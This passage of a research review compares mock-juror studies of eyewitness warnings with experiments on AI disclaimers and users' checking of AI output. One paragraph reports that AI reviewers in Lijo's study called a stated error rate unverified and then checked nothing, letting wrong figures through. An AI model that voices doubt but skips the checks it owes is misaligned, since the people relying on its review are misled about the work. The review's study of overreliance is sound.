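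In the 1989 experiment, 538 undergraduates watched versions of the same trial. The good and poor conditions were much the same as in the team's Telfaire experiment. In the poor ones, the robber wore a disguise and showed a gun, the witness identified him two weeks later, and the police gave her suggestive instructions at the lineup. Most of the students also heard a psychologist hired by the defence. He explained that people reconstruct memories instead of replaying them, and described the effects of stress, weapons, delay and suggestive lineups. He also said that confidence has little to do with accuracy. The prosecutor then challenged him, pointing out that he had only ever testified for defendants, that much of his research used college students and that he was earning about 60 dollars an hour.

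Penrod and Cutler report the results as standardised differences (d), the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual answers. This d is not the d′ of signal detection theory. Without the expert, the quality of the conditions barely affected how likely students thought the identification was to be correct (d = 0.12). With him, the effect was 0.53. The witness's confidence raised her credibility by 0.52 without the expert but by only 0.11 with him. The expert raised students' sensitivity without a skepticism effect, as those who heard him were about as willing to convict overall as those who didn't.

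For verdicts, the gain depended on the kind of testimony the expert gave. When he only described the research, the conditions affected verdicts by 0.94, compared with 0.20 when no expert testified. The figure was 0.08 when he also quoted percentages from experiments, and 0.24 when he added his own opinion of the identification as well.

It is hard to see why a few percentages would undo the lesson, so chance may have contributed to these figures. If the 20 versions of the trial had equal numbers of viewers, about 108 students heard the purely descriptive testimony, and the 95% interval around 0.94 runs from roughly 0.5 to 1.3. The interval for students who heard no expert runs from about −0.2 to 0.6. The improvement is probably real, but it could be much smaller than it looks, especially as it comes from the most successful of four kinds of testimony.

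Some of the students also overcorrected. In the purely descriptive testimony, the expert told them that confidence was a weak sign of accuracy, but they treated it as a sign of error and were less inclined to convict when the witness was more confident (d = −0.29).

The students in Penrod and Cutler's experiment who heard no expert already knew that disguises, long delays and biased lineup instructions make identifications less accurate. Of the factors in the poor conditions, only the effect of the visible gun was new to them. Their ratings of how much a disguise mattered differed by 2.30 between the good and poor conditions, a very large difference, but their judgments of the witness and the defendant differed by no more than 0.20. Penrod and Cutler call the skill these students lacked "integration", the ability to make decisions that reflect what one knows.

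### Later experiments with experts

In a follow-up with 290 undergraduates, the same team compared several kinds of expert, including a psychologist appointed by the court. The researchers reused the footage of the defence expert's answers and replaced only the lawyers' questions with a judge's. Students who heard the court-appointed expert convicted less often than those who heard no expert (30% against 57%), but were no better at taking account of the conditions. The Telfaire result that Cutler, Dexter and Penrod published in 1990 appears to come from this experiment.

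The defence's own expert produced no skepticism effect this time either. He again seemed to raise sensitivity, but in this smaller sample the increase was not statistically significant. Penrod and Cutler suggest that jurors weighed him together with the other witnesses because both sides had questioned him, but considered the court's expert separately. The content of the testimony can't explain the difference, because it was identical for both experts.

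Oddly, the only version with a statistically significant gain in sensitivity was the one in which the prosecution hired a second psychologist to criticise the first. The conviction rate in that version was 42%. Perhaps students decided that the eyewitness evidence must be important because both sides had hired an expert. Only about 48 students received each kind of advice, so the ranking of the experts is uncertain.

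Other researchers have had less success. *How effective are the cross-examination and expert testimony safeguards?* (Devenport, Stinson and colleagues, 2002) reports an experiment in which 800 mock jurors saw a trial where the police might have biased the lineup by surrounding the suspect with people who didn't resemble the culprit, giving the witness suggestive instructions, or showing all the faces at once instead of one at a time. Jurors noticed badly chosen faces without help, and expert testimony made them more sensitive only to the biased instructions. Devenport's earlier dissertation on the same three biases, *Does expert psychological testimony improve juror sensitivity to lineup suggestiveness?*, found no evidence that an expert made jurors either more sensitive or more skeptical.

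The jurors may not have been wrong to ignore how the police presented the faces. Seale-Carlisle, Quigley-McBride and colleagues (2024), in *New insights on expert opinion about eyewitness memory research*, surveyed 76 scientists and found them divided on whether it is better to show faces one at a time, a method earlier experts may have favoured. Experimenters who treat this method as a sign of a strong identification will therefore mark jurors down for not learning something that may be false.

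In the 2017 experiment by Jones and colleagues, expert testimony lowered convictions across the board. Jurors did not take into account how good a view the witness had, even when they heard both the expert and the judge's instruction.

*An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* reports Leippe and Eisenstadt's tally of experiments on expert testimony from before 1995. Experts made jurors more skeptical in 10 of 12 experiments. Only eight could show whether jurors had become more sensitive to the quality of the eyewitness evidence, and in two of those they had. In *The Intractability of Inaccurate Eyewitness Identification* (2018), the federal judge Rakoff and the psychologist Loftus also call the results mixed.

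The tally probably makes experts look somewhat worse than they are. Penrod and Cutler point out that several of the early experiments didn't vary the quality of the witness, so they couldn't separate skepticism from better judgment. Counting only statistically significant results also tends to miss gains in sensitivity, which take a larger sample to detect. Even so, it is far from typical for an expert to make jurors more discerning.

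### Witnesses who were really right or wrong

Nearly all of these experiments used scripted witnesses, whose testimony was neither right nor wrong. The psychologists Kristy Martire and Richard Kemp objected that such experiments measure jurors' sensitivity to accuracy only indirectly. The measure works if the features that make a witness look strong predict accuracy well.

How well a juror can tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones depends on how much accuracy differs between groups of witnesses, as figures from a 1980 experiment by Wells, Lindsay and Tousignant illustrate. They filmed 108 witnesses, knowing which had identified the right person, and sorted them into groups that were right 33%, 50% and 74% of the time. Suppose a juror hears equal numbers of witnesses from the best and worst groups, believes everyone in the best and disbelieves everyone in the worst. The juror will believe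 69% of the accurate witnesses and 28% of the mistaken ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. Now suppose the two groups had been right 60% and 50% of the time. Following the same rule, the juror would believe 55% of the accurate witnesses and 44% of the mistaken ones. The d′ would fall to about 0.25, and 45% of the juror's judgments would be wrong. In a scripted trial, an experimenter would score the juror as perfectly sensitive in both cases.

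Mock jurors in the 1980 experiment distinguished somewhat between the groups. After about five and a half minutes of expert testimony, they believed fewer witnesses overall. They also seemed to distinguish between the groups a little better, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

Martire and Kemp's experiments used real witnesses to a staged crime. Martire's *Helping jurors to evaluate eyewitness identifications* reports four of them, with 867 participants in all. Mock jurors were no better at telling accurate witnesses from mistaken ones after hearing an expert than after hearing a judge's instruction. Errors in the expert's testimony made no difference, which suggests that participants weren't applying much of it. In Martire and Kemp's 2009 study, participants seemed to understand what the expert said about confidence and accuracy but didn't use it to judge the witness.

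Martire then tested whether experts could do the task themselves in a fifth experiment. In it, 145 people with different levels of expertise judged which filmed witnesses were accurate, and the experts did no better than laypeople. Experts who can't identify mistaken witnesses are unlikely to be able to teach jurors to do it quickly.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that a lecture on memory helps people judge an individual witness. They are weaker evidence on whether it helps people compare one case with another. As Leverick objected, the witnesses in the 2009 study had all seen the crime under the same conditions, so research on lighting, distance and weapons couldn't help. An expert who was no help in Martire's experiments could still help a juror decide how far to trust a glimpse from across a dark street. The 1980 experiment had the fairest design of these, because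 the witnesses' accuracy was known and they came from both more and less accurate groups. It found more skepticism and at most a small gain in sensitivity.

### The I-I-Eye method

If jurors already know a fair amount but don't apply it, an obvious remedy is to teach them a procedure. Richard Wise, a lawyer and psychologist, devised the interview-identification-eyewitness factor method, or I-I-Eye. The Jury Expert's *The Interview-Identification-Eyewitness Factor (I-I-Eye) Method for Analyzing Eyewitness Testimony* (2013) sets out four steps:

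1. Look at how the police interviewed the witness. Did they get as much accurate information as they could, or did they contaminate the witness's memory or inflate the witness's confidence?
2. Look at how they ran the identification. If either this or the interview was substantially biased, assume that the testimony is inaccurate, unless conditions at the crime were unusually good or there is substantial corroborating evidence.
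3. If the police followed proper procedures, or an exception applies, consider the conditions of the crime. These include the witness's view, any weapon and the lighting.
4. Answer a set of summary questions and decide how accurate the testimony is likely to be.

The order matters because a bad interview or lineup can change what the witness remembers about everything else. If a detective tells a witness that she must have had a good view, she may later testify that she did. Unlike a list of factors to consider, the second step also gives jurors a default conclusion and the conditions that would overturn it.

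Pawlenko, Safer, Wise and Holfeld tested a shortened version on 293 psychology students, who each looked at 24 slides and then read a 27-page trial transcript. One group's slides taught I-I-Eye, another's explained the five factors that the US Supreme Court set out in *Neil v. Biggers* (1972), and a third group's gave general advice about jury duty. In the trial, a shop assistant had died in a robbery, and the case rested on one eyewitness. The transcript had a strong and a weak version, both describing the same crime. In the strong version, the police handled the witness properly on 11 points, such as having an officer who didn't know the suspect run the photo lineup, and in the weak version they got all 11 wrong.

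| Slides | Guilty, weak testimony | Guilty, strong testimony | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jury duty | 30% | 30% | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| *Neil v. Biggers* factors | 36% | 27% | −0.25 | 0.49 |
| I-I-Eye | 16% | 55% | 1.12 | 0.43 |

The I-I-Eye slides sharply raised sensitivity and hardly moved the criterion. This is almost the opposite of what the Henderson instruction did in the experiment by Papailiou and colleagues, where the criterion rose and sensitivity didn't change. Much of the change came from students being more willing to convict on strong testimony. They also convicted less often on weak testimony than students who saw the jury duty slides, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. The gap between conviction rates on strong and weak testimony was larger than in the jury duty group. With about 49 students per group, the 95% interval for that increase is wide, from roughly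 14 to 64 percentage points, but well above zero.

Students who had seen the I-I-Eye slides were also much more likely to mention the interview and the lineup when giving their reasons. The others more often complained about the lack of forensic evidence, such as blood or fingerprints, although the subject never came up in the transcripts.

However, the two transcripts differed on police procedure, which the I-I-Eye slides emphasised. The *Biggers* factors are the witness's view, attention, earlier description and confidence at the lineup, and the time that had passed. The view, attention, delay and confidence at the identification were the same in both transcripts, so students who had learned the *Biggers* factors had little or nothing to apply them to. The experiment shows that jurors can learn to use information that matters in a case, but it doesn't separate the value of the four-step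 procedure from the value of hearing about the right factors.

A later experiment comes closer to separating them. Wise and Kehn (2020), in *Can the effectiveness of eyewitness expert testimony be improved?*, had participants read a transcript with no expert, a standard expert or an expert who used I-I-Eye. The standard expert increased participants' knowledge of eyewitness factors but didn't affect their verdicts. Participants who read the I-I-Eye expert convicted significantly more often when the eyewitness testimony was strong than when it was weak, while those who read no expert didn't. Wise and Kehn conclude that the method worked because it also explained how to use the knowledge. That is plausible and fits Penrod and Cutler's account of integration, but a significant gap in one group and not in another is weaker evidence than a direct test of whether the gaps differ.

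Murphy and colleagues ran another experiment in which the case included circumstantial evidence as well as an eyewitness. Again, only the I-I-Eye group distinguished strong testimony from weak. Wise helped run all three tests of his own method, and he and his colleagues said in a 2014 review that it needed much more research. The rewritten Henderson instruction borrowed from I-I-Eye, and the gain it produced suggests that other researchers can get the method to work.

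Papailiou and colleagues doubt that courts would adopt the slides. It isn't clear whether a judge or an expert would present them, and judges are more used to reading a text aloud than to teaching a class.

### Confidence at the lineup and confidence in court

At Uriah Courtney's trial, two witnesses identified him with complete certainty as the man who had attacked a 16-year-old. The victim said she would never forget what he looked like. But when she first saw his photograph, she had told the police it was "most similar", that she was not sure, and that her confidence was 60%. Courtney received a life sentence and served eight years before DNA tests excluded him. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Eyewitness Identification* (2025), which explains the science to judges, uses his case to show how confidence can grow while accuracy stays the same.

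A witness can grow more confident when a detective tells her that she picked the right man, or when she hears that somebody else picked him too. Repeated questioning can have the same effect. By the trial, her certainty reflects these influences as well as her memory.

For a long time, experts taught jurors a simpler lesson, that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Penrod and Cutler cited an analysis of 35 tests in which the average correlation between the two was only 0.25. But the scientists whom Seale-Carlisle and colleagues surveyed in 2024 accepted that a witness's initial confidence can be informative if the police collected it at a properly run lineup.

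Some of the older warnings therefore taught too general a lesson. The Henderson instruction, for example, tells jurors that a witness's level of confidence may not by itself indicate reliability. That is sound advice about the testimony at Courtney's trial, but a juror who applied it to the victim's first statement would have ignored the best clue in the case. According to the figures Helm and Chen gave their participants, the odds of a correct identification rise from about 2 to 1 when the witness's confidence is low to 19 to 1 when it is high. A warning to disregard all confidence would lower jurors' sensitivity even if they followed it perfectly.

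Critics of the revised view include Rakoff and Loftus, who argued in 2018 that even confidence at the lineup depends partly on personality, and that the evidence linking confidence to accuracy was mixed. The revised view also applies only to lineups that follow proper procedure, which excludes many real cases. In Courtney's lineup, only two of the other five men had any facial hair, his goatee was the most conspicuous, and the officer in charge knew which man was the suspect. High initial confidence would have meant much less there than at a fair lineup.

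Garrett, Crozier and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitizing jurors to eyewitness confidence using "reason-based" judicial instructions*, turned the distinction into a short instruction in which the judge gives jurors reasons to discount how confident the witness is in court and to look instead at how confident the witness was at the lineup. In their first study, 1,614 people representative of the US population watched videos of testimony and instructions. The new instruction reduced guilty votes, but that result alone could have been another skepticism effect.

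Their second study, with 2,911 people, tested for sensitivity. Each participant saw a witness whose initial confidence had been either low or high. The researchers also varied whether the judge told jurors what they should do, with phrases such as "You should consider". Jurors who heard both the reasons and the directive distinguished better between the more and less reliable witnesses than jurors who heard the other instructions. This is good evidence of a sensitivity effect, and the sample was almost nine times as large as that in the Henderson experiment by Papailiou and colleagues.

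Lockamyeir and colleagues found something similar with even less text. In three experiments, potential jurors looked at photo lineups and read a witness's statement of confidence, made either immediately after the identification or much later in court. Without instructions, they thought the suspect was more likely to be guilty when the witness expressed high confidence, regardless of when the statement was made. Part of the Henderson instruction reduced the influence of high confidence in court. Simple directives from an eyewitness expert were better at helping participants distinguish between the two kinds of statement. The participants rated guilt without sitting through a trial, so there was little else to distract them from the directives.

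Other advice about confidence has failed, including the warnings tested by Pennekamp and Rubínová and by Helm and Chen. Those warnings may have failed because they required a finer judgment. Participants had to work out how much more to trust a moderately confident witness than a hesitant one, and Pennekamp and Rubínová found that people didn't distinguish low confidence from medium. Garrett and colleagues only asked jurors to choose which of two statements to use, and compared low initial confidence with high.

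Garrett (2020), one of the researchers behind the new instruction, argues in *Judging Eyewitness Evidence* that even the best instructions about witness confidence may confuse jurors. He would instead prohibit courtroom identifications and let witnesses describe only what they saw at the crime and at the lineup. Jurors would then not see how confident a witness is when making an identification in court, so they would not need a warning about it.

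### Content, specificity and procedure

The experiments differ in so many ways that any explanation of why some interventions worked is partly inference. The table lists the main differences.

| Intervention | Guidance on using the information | Sensitivity | Overall willingness to convict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence expert (Penrod and Cutler, 538 students) | Expert relates research to the crime | Rose | Unchanged |
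| Court-appointed expert (Penrod and Cutler) | Same testimony | No gain | Fell |
| Expert (Jones and colleagues) | Not reported | No gain | Fell |
| Standard expert (Wise and Kehn) | None comparable to I-I-Eye | No gain | Unchanged |
| I-I-Eye slides (The Jury Expert) | Ordered procedure | Rose | Little changed |
| Reason-based instruction with directive (Garrett and colleagues) | Which statement of confidence to use | Rose | Fell in the first study |

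Correct content is clearly not enough. The standard expert in Wise and Kehn's study taught people about eyewitness factors but did not change their verdicts. The court-appointed expert only made people more skeptical, although the same words had worked better when a defence witness said them.

More detail isn't reliably better either. Penrod and Cutler describe a 1986 experiment in which Fox and Walters compared a general lecture on memory with testimony about 12 specific factors. The specific testimony lowered belief in the witness further, but neither version made people better at discounting the witness's confidence. Garrett and colleagues, by contrast, succeeded with a single point. Advice may work better when it directs jurors to a fact they can find in the evidence, such as what the witness told the police at the lineup, and tells them what to conclude from it.

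The evidence for teaching a procedure comes mainly from I-I-Eye, with some support from *Evaluating witness testimony* (Helm, 2021). In an online experiment with 411 mock jurors, Helm compared a basic direction, which gave research conclusions without background or examples, with a fuller "training" direction. The training direction improved jurors' knowledge more and was better at helping them apply it.

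Both I-I-Eye and the reason-based instruction can also lead a juror to believe a witness. If the police ran a fair lineup and the witness was sure at the time, the advice counts in the witness's favour. Many warnings give only reasons for doubt, and jurors may respond by doubting everyone. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the Henderson instruction also includes factors that make an identification more reliable, and it mostly failed.

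The 1989 result for the defence expert is hard to reconcile with any theory that jurors mainly need a procedure. He gave them no steps to follow, although he discussed how the crime and the lineup might have affected this particular witness, which left jurors less to work out for themselves. The court-appointed expert did exactly the same, but the result was different. To settle the question, researchers would have to give every group the same facts about memory and vary only whether jurors also learn a procedure for using them.

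Interventions raised sensitivity only in experiments where the researchers didn't know whether the witness was accurate, so Martire and Kemp's objection applies to all of these results. The objection is especially strong against I-I-Eye, because a juror who follows the method will usually reject testimony from a badly run lineup, even though some witnesses at such lineups pick the right man. In these experiments, rejecting those accurate witnesses counts as a success.

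## Why general warnings might fail, and what the courtroom record predicts for AI

Most warnings to mock jurors either changed nothing or made them doubt strong and weak witnesses alike. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and most of them are also reasons to expect disclaimers on AI systems to fail.

### A general warning doesn't identify the error

Suppose a user believes that 2% of an AI's answers are wrong, and a disclaimer persuades them that the figure is 5%. They now have reason to doubt every answer a little more, but the disclaimer doesn't help them tell which answers are wrong. In signal detection terms, the best cutoff β\* rises by a factor of about 2.6, while d′ stays the same. A user who responds perfectly to the disclaimer will therefore show a pure skepticism effect, unless they check the answers.

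*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) starts from the same problem. In its model, users may know an AI's benchmark scores or have heard anecdotes about it, but they can't observe how reliable it is on the task in front of them.

The Henderson instruction contains much more than an error rate, but Papailiou and colleagues suspect that it leaves jurors in a similar position. Jurors hear that high stress and a brief view make an identification less reliable, but not how much stress is high or how short a view is brief. If they can't tell whether a witness was too stressed or saw the culprit too briefly to be reliable, they may give the defendant the benefit of the doubt even when the witness is good. Papailiou and colleagues consider this a partial explanation at best, because some faults in their weak lineup, such as having too few photographs, were obvious.

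### Confidence and fluency

*Evaluating witness testimony* notes that in the US survey where 63% of the public likened memory to a video camera, 37% agreed that one confident eyewitness's testimony should be enough to convict. None of the experts agreed with either statement.

This habit may mislead people more with language models than with witnesses. An unsure witness often sounds unsure, at least at the first lineup. But Ibrahim and colleagues point out that language models can present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident style as facts, and that users may mistake that style for reliability.

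If people judge outputs mainly by how they sound, a general warning will make them reject the clumsiest outputs first, whether or not they are wrong, and keep accepting polished errors. An experimenter who plants odd-looking errors will therefore overestimate how well the warning works on polished ones, which matter most.

### Attention

According to communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people don't normally evaluate whether what they hear is true. Levine writes in *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection Is Superior to Direct Deception Detection* that unless something triggers suspicion, "people passively believe others". This is usually sensible, because most of what people tell each other is honest and cooperation would be difficult without this trust.

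The theory is about lies, so it doesn't directly apply to a machine's mistakes. But Blanchard and colleagues think something similar may happen with a company's chatbot, because customers are trying to get something done, such as checking a reservation, rather than evaluating the chatbot. They may no longer be thinking about a disclaimer they read at the start when an error appears. A contradiction in the answer itself would be more likely to make them doubt it.

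Some evidence goes against the idea that people are credulous by default. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* cites a meta-analysis with more than 190,000 participants, in which people more often rejected true information than accepted false information. However, such studies usually ask participants to judge whether something is true, which itself triggers suspicion. The same people might be much less critical while booking a flight. If so, experiments that ask people to rate an AI's accuracy will make warnings look more effective than they are in ordinary use.

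People may notice a warning at first but soon stop paying attention to it. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of computer security research, describes a study in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) describes habituation to such warnings in the brain's responses as well as in behaviour. A permanent disclaimer under a chatbot's answers should soon have no effect, even if it had one on the first day.

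People may not fully habituate to warnings. In two laboratory experiments, *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior* found that fraud warnings made people slower to act on mobile payments, especially when the risk was moderate. This suggests they were still thinking about the warnings, although slower decisions aren't necessarily better.

### Existing doubts and the source of the warning

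A warning can also fail because people already believe it. Joshua Gans, an economist who helped design an AI teaching assistant, argues that most people know language models are unreliable. If he is right, a disclaimer should affect newcomers and very trusting users, but few others.

Helm's 2021 experiment with mock jurors gives this explanation mixed support. Among jurors who received no direction about eyewitnesses, 74% agreed that a witness's confidence can depend on things unrelated to accuracy, so most already knew what a warning about confident witnesses would tell them. But only 49% knew that witnesses sometimes pick out someone they have seen in another context. The basic direction mentioned this possibility but didn't significantly increase that percentage.

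Jurors' response may also depend on who gives the warning. Papailiou and colleagues suggest that jurors who trust the judge may take a long warning as the judge's hint that the testimony in this particular case is bad. They may then dismiss the witness without applying the details of the instruction. This could explain why the court-appointed expert in Cutler, Penrod and Dexter's study produced only skepticism, whereas the same testimony from a defence witness didn't. To test the idea, researchers would need to have someone other than the judge give jurors the Henderson text.

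A company's disclaimer is unlikely to work as a hint, because it appears under every answer. Gans reads it as a legal statement that amounts to "don't blame us if this isn't reliable", and notes that it comes with no guidance on how to check. The company is also usually promoting the product, and Blanchard and colleagues argue that marketing a tool as reliable or already vetted invites people to treat its answers as checked. They cite DoNotPay, which received a $193,000 penalty from the US Federal Trade Commission after marketing its chatbot, without evidence, as equivalent to a human lawyer. A company's disclaimer may therefore cause no doubt at all, unlike a judge's warning, which may cause too much.

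### When checking is worth the effort

Even a user who reads a warning and believes it may reasonably decide not to check. Let p be the chance, as the user sees it, that an output is wrong, and q the chance that a check would find the error. Let L be the loss that finding the error would avoid, and k the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile if

$$p \times q \times L > k$$

This simplifies a condition that Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) derive in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, a mathematical model of workers who can hand tasks to an AI. In their model, L is the worker's gain from getting a task right instead of wrong, times the chance that their own attempt would succeed, minus the cost of redoing the task.

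Suppose a check takes 3 minutes and finds half of all errors, and each error it finds saves 100 minutes of trouble later.

| Situation | p | k (minutes) | p × q × L (minutes) | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0.02 | 3 | 1 | No |
| After a general warning | 0.05 | 3 | 2.5 | No |
| After a flag on this output | 0.20 | 3 | 10 | Yes |
| After a general warning, with a quicker check | 0.05 | 2 | 2.5 | Yes |

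The general warning more than doubles the user's estimate of the error rate, but checking is only worthwhile above 6%. If 5 of 100 outputs are wrong, checking them all would take 300 minutes and save 250. A user who doesn't check will accept all five wrong outputs, which is overreliance as most experiments measure it, even though the user hasn't reasoned badly.

Now suppose the system flags 10 of the 100 outputs, and two of those are wrong. Checking only these 10 takes 30 minutes and saves 100 minutes on average. The other 90 outputs contain three errors, a rate of 3.3%, so the user can reasonably leave them unchecked. The AI makes the same five errors as before, but the user now knows which outputs are worth checking.

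A general warning can still be useful if it raises p past the threshold. If 10% of outputs are wrong and the user thinks only 2% are, learning the correct figure makes every output worth checking. Sensitivity then rises because each successful check reveals something about a particular output. But an exaggerated warning wastes time. If it convinces the user that the error rate is 10% when it is 5%, they will check everything and lose 50 minutes per 100 outputs.

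The threshold also makes behaviour hard to predict from averages. Huang and colleagues show that small differences in people's ability to check the AI's output may lead one worker to verify it and another to accept it blindly. The same disclaimer could therefore reduce overreliance a lot in one office and not at all in another.

Employers and workers may also put different values on L. If the worker loses 40 minutes to a missed error but the firm loses 400, then at an error rate of 5% a check saves the worker 1 minute on average and the firm 10. The worker skips the 3-minute check, though the firm would want it done. Another warning about the error rate doesn't address this conflict. Making the worker bear more of the loss might, and so might making the check quicker.

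People do seem to overrely on AI less when checking its answers takes less effort or brings a larger reward. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. An explanation of the AI's answer reduced overreliance only when the maze was hard, because checking the explanation was then much less work than finding the exit alone. Overreliance also fell when explanations were easier to follow or when people were paid more for correct answers.

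*The Checking Problem* (2026), which is about AI in regulated firms, makes a similar point about k. If the effort of checking limits the use of AI, buyers should ask whether they can trace its citations as well as how accurate it is. Using AI to extract fields from documents can be worthwhile even if someone reviews every output, because looking up a field is quick. In work that depends on judgment, a proper check can take almost as long as making the decision.

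*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested a related model on AI reviewers instead of people. The reviewers checked nine financial figures in briefs that another AI had written. Their instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes of lost time and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures saved time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. When Lijo told the reviewers the true error rate, they nearly always checked every figure or none, and they switched from none to all at an error rate somewhere between 2% and 5%.

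Lijo then gave them drafts with a true error rate of 30%. Reviewers who knew this let no errors through. Reviewers who were told the rate was 3% looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of their briefs went out with a wrong figure. Another group was given the 3% figure but told to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of that group's 40 reviews, the AI called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. This is only weak evidence about people, who don't get their costs in a prompt, but it shows that a reviewer can express doubt and still not check.

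### Four predictions

Many of the relevant AI experiments are already published, so nobody can forecast their results now. But it is possible to ask what someone who knew only the courtroom research and the checking model would have expected:

1. General disclaimers will either have no effect or produce a skepticism effect. A rise in sensitivity would count against this prediction, unless users had a quick way to check the outputs.
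2. Cues about individual outputs will raise sensitivity if they are accurate. An inaccurate cue could lower it, by drawing attention away from the real errors.
3. People can learn about AI errors in training without making better decisions afterwards.
4. Advice that names where errors occur and how to check for them will do better than a general disclaimer.

The courtroom evidence for the first prediction is the strongest, since both the Telfaire and Henderson instructions mostly had one of these two results.

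The second prediction relies more on the checking model, because nobody in a trial attaches a reliable probability to each witness. The closest equivalent is Papailiou and colleagues' proposal to let judges skip the lineup warning when the police have followed the best procedures. In their experiment, 9% of jurors convicted on the weak identification after hearing the Henderson instruction, and 26% convicted on the strong one without hearing it. A judge who gave the warning only when the identification was weak would have produced a gap in conviction rates of 17 percentage points instead of 3, and a d′ of about 0.7. The judge's sorting would have produced this gap without jurors becoming any more discerning. This only works if judges can tell good procedures from bad, just as flagging AI outputs only works if the system can detect which of its answers are doubtful.

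On the third point, the standard expert in Wise and Kehn's study improved jurors' knowledge but not their verdicts. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* also reports a study by Alonzo and Lane, in which people's survey answers about eyewitness factors didn't predict how they assessed a witness's accuracy. A quiz at the end of an AI training course may be equally poor at predicting what people do at work.

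I-I-Eye and the reason-based instruction about confidence support the fourth prediction, as do the verdicts in *Evaluating witness testimony*. In its weak case, one witness named the defendant only after seeing him in the street, and the other only after hearing his name from her. The longer training direction explained, with examples, how this sort of contamination happens. It lowered convictions on weak evidence from 41% to 24% and left them almost unchanged on strong evidence (72% without it, 73% with it). The basic direction didn't significantly affect verdicts, although it made people somewhat less inclined to think that the defendant was responsible. The evidence that the training direction affected weak and strong cases differently is only suggestive (p = 0.096). The training direction also explained the exact problem in the weak case, whereas people who write advice for AI users won't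 always know in advance what will go wrong.

### How AI overseers differ from jurors

Most differences between courtrooms and AI use make a general disclaimer more likely to have no effect and less likely to cause the broad skepticism seen in some mock trials.

A juror who is unsure is supposed to acquit, so doubt leads directly to a decision. An unsure AI user who rejects an output usually has to do the work themselves, so accepting it is easier. The same amount of doubt should therefore produce fewer rejections from AI users than from jurors. The exceptions are jobs in which rejecting an output takes little effort, such as dismissing a suggested line of code, and there a warning might well produce skepticism.

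Jurors also hear the judge's warning once or twice, with little else to do, whereas an AI overseer may see the same disclaimer thousands of times with other work waiting. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that people may accept a model's output without verifying it when a task demands more time or attention than they have. Time pressure effectively raises k, which weakens the case for every remedy that depends on checking. This is a particular problem for the fourth prediction, because a procedure with several steps only helps someone who has time to follow it.

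AI overseers sometimes find out whether their judgments were right, which jurors almost never do. This feedback lets them learn where a system fails and practise using that knowledge, so training that includes it could work better than courtroom education did. But in ordinary use, people may mostly learn to check less carefully. If 1% of outputs are wrong, even an overseer who would notice every error has a 60% chance of seeing none in the first 50. Lijo calculates that an auditor would have to check 352 drafts in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%. Few people are likely to check that many before trusting the system.

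AI systems are also usually right, at least in the settings where people keep using them, and they keep improving. In the example above, an error rate of 1% reduces the value of a check to half a minute. A general warning would then make checking seem worthwhile only if it led the user to overestimate the error rate sixfold. Gans expects attention to dip as systems become more reliable, but rejects making them worse to keep people alert. He asks professors who want an imperfect AI teaching assistant why they don't choose a textbook with known errors.

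In Lijo's model, a rational worker checks a better AI's output less, by just enough that the finished work contains as many errors as before. The improvement saves time, but the work becomes more accurate only once the AI is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile. This exact balance depends on assumptions about how quickly people find errors, but it is a reason not to expect overreliance to disappear as AI improves.

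As an AI system improves, a list of its weak points may also go out of date with the next release, and people who follow the list will then check the wrong things. Experts had to revise what they taught about confidence even though human memory doesn't change between one trial and the next. The fourth prediction should therefore hold best soon after someone has tested the current system.

Unlike jurors, who have to decide only on the evidence they are given, many AI users can open the cited source, run the code or repeat the calculation. A general disclaimer could therefore raise sensitivity among AI users by prompting them to check, which it can't do for jurors. To test this, an experimenter has to let participants check the outputs and record whether they do.

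## Experiments with disclaimers on AI answers

"ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info" is a very general warning. Only a handful of researchers have compared a notice like this with no notice. Most of them used models now several generations old, from GPT-3.5 in 2023 to GPT-4o in 2024, and most chose or planted the errors themselves. They therefore measured only how people responded to those answers, and newer models make fewer mistakes.

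### Medical students and ambiguous cases

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested that warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. The student then saw feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, explaining why the other diagnosis was correct, and could switch. Randomly chosen students saw the warning displayed prominently with the feedback. Students switched 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% of the time with it.

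Despite its title, this trial isn't a clean test of overreliance. The researchers wrote every case to fit both diagnoses, so neither switching to ChatGPT's diagnosis nor keeping the original one was a mistake. The trial shows how often students followed ChatGPT, but it doesn't show whether they followed it when they should have.

Few students followed ChatGPT's advice. With only two options, the average weight of advice is the share of students who switched. It was 0.15, half the 0.30 average in an earlier meta-analysis of advice-taking. Kıyak and colleagues conclude that the students' opinion of ChatGPT was already near a "behavioural floor" and that a warning couldn't lower it much further. This is close to Gans's view that people already believe what they read in disclaimers.

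That may be right, but the trial was too imprecise to show it. The odds ratio for switching with the warning was 1.09, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 2.59. Since 15.3% of students switched without the warning, this interval corresponds to a switching rate between about 8% and 32% with it. There was also weak evidence that the warning made students think harder. Among those who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the warned students explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the others (p = 0.059).

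### A disclaimer, highlighting and an implicit answer

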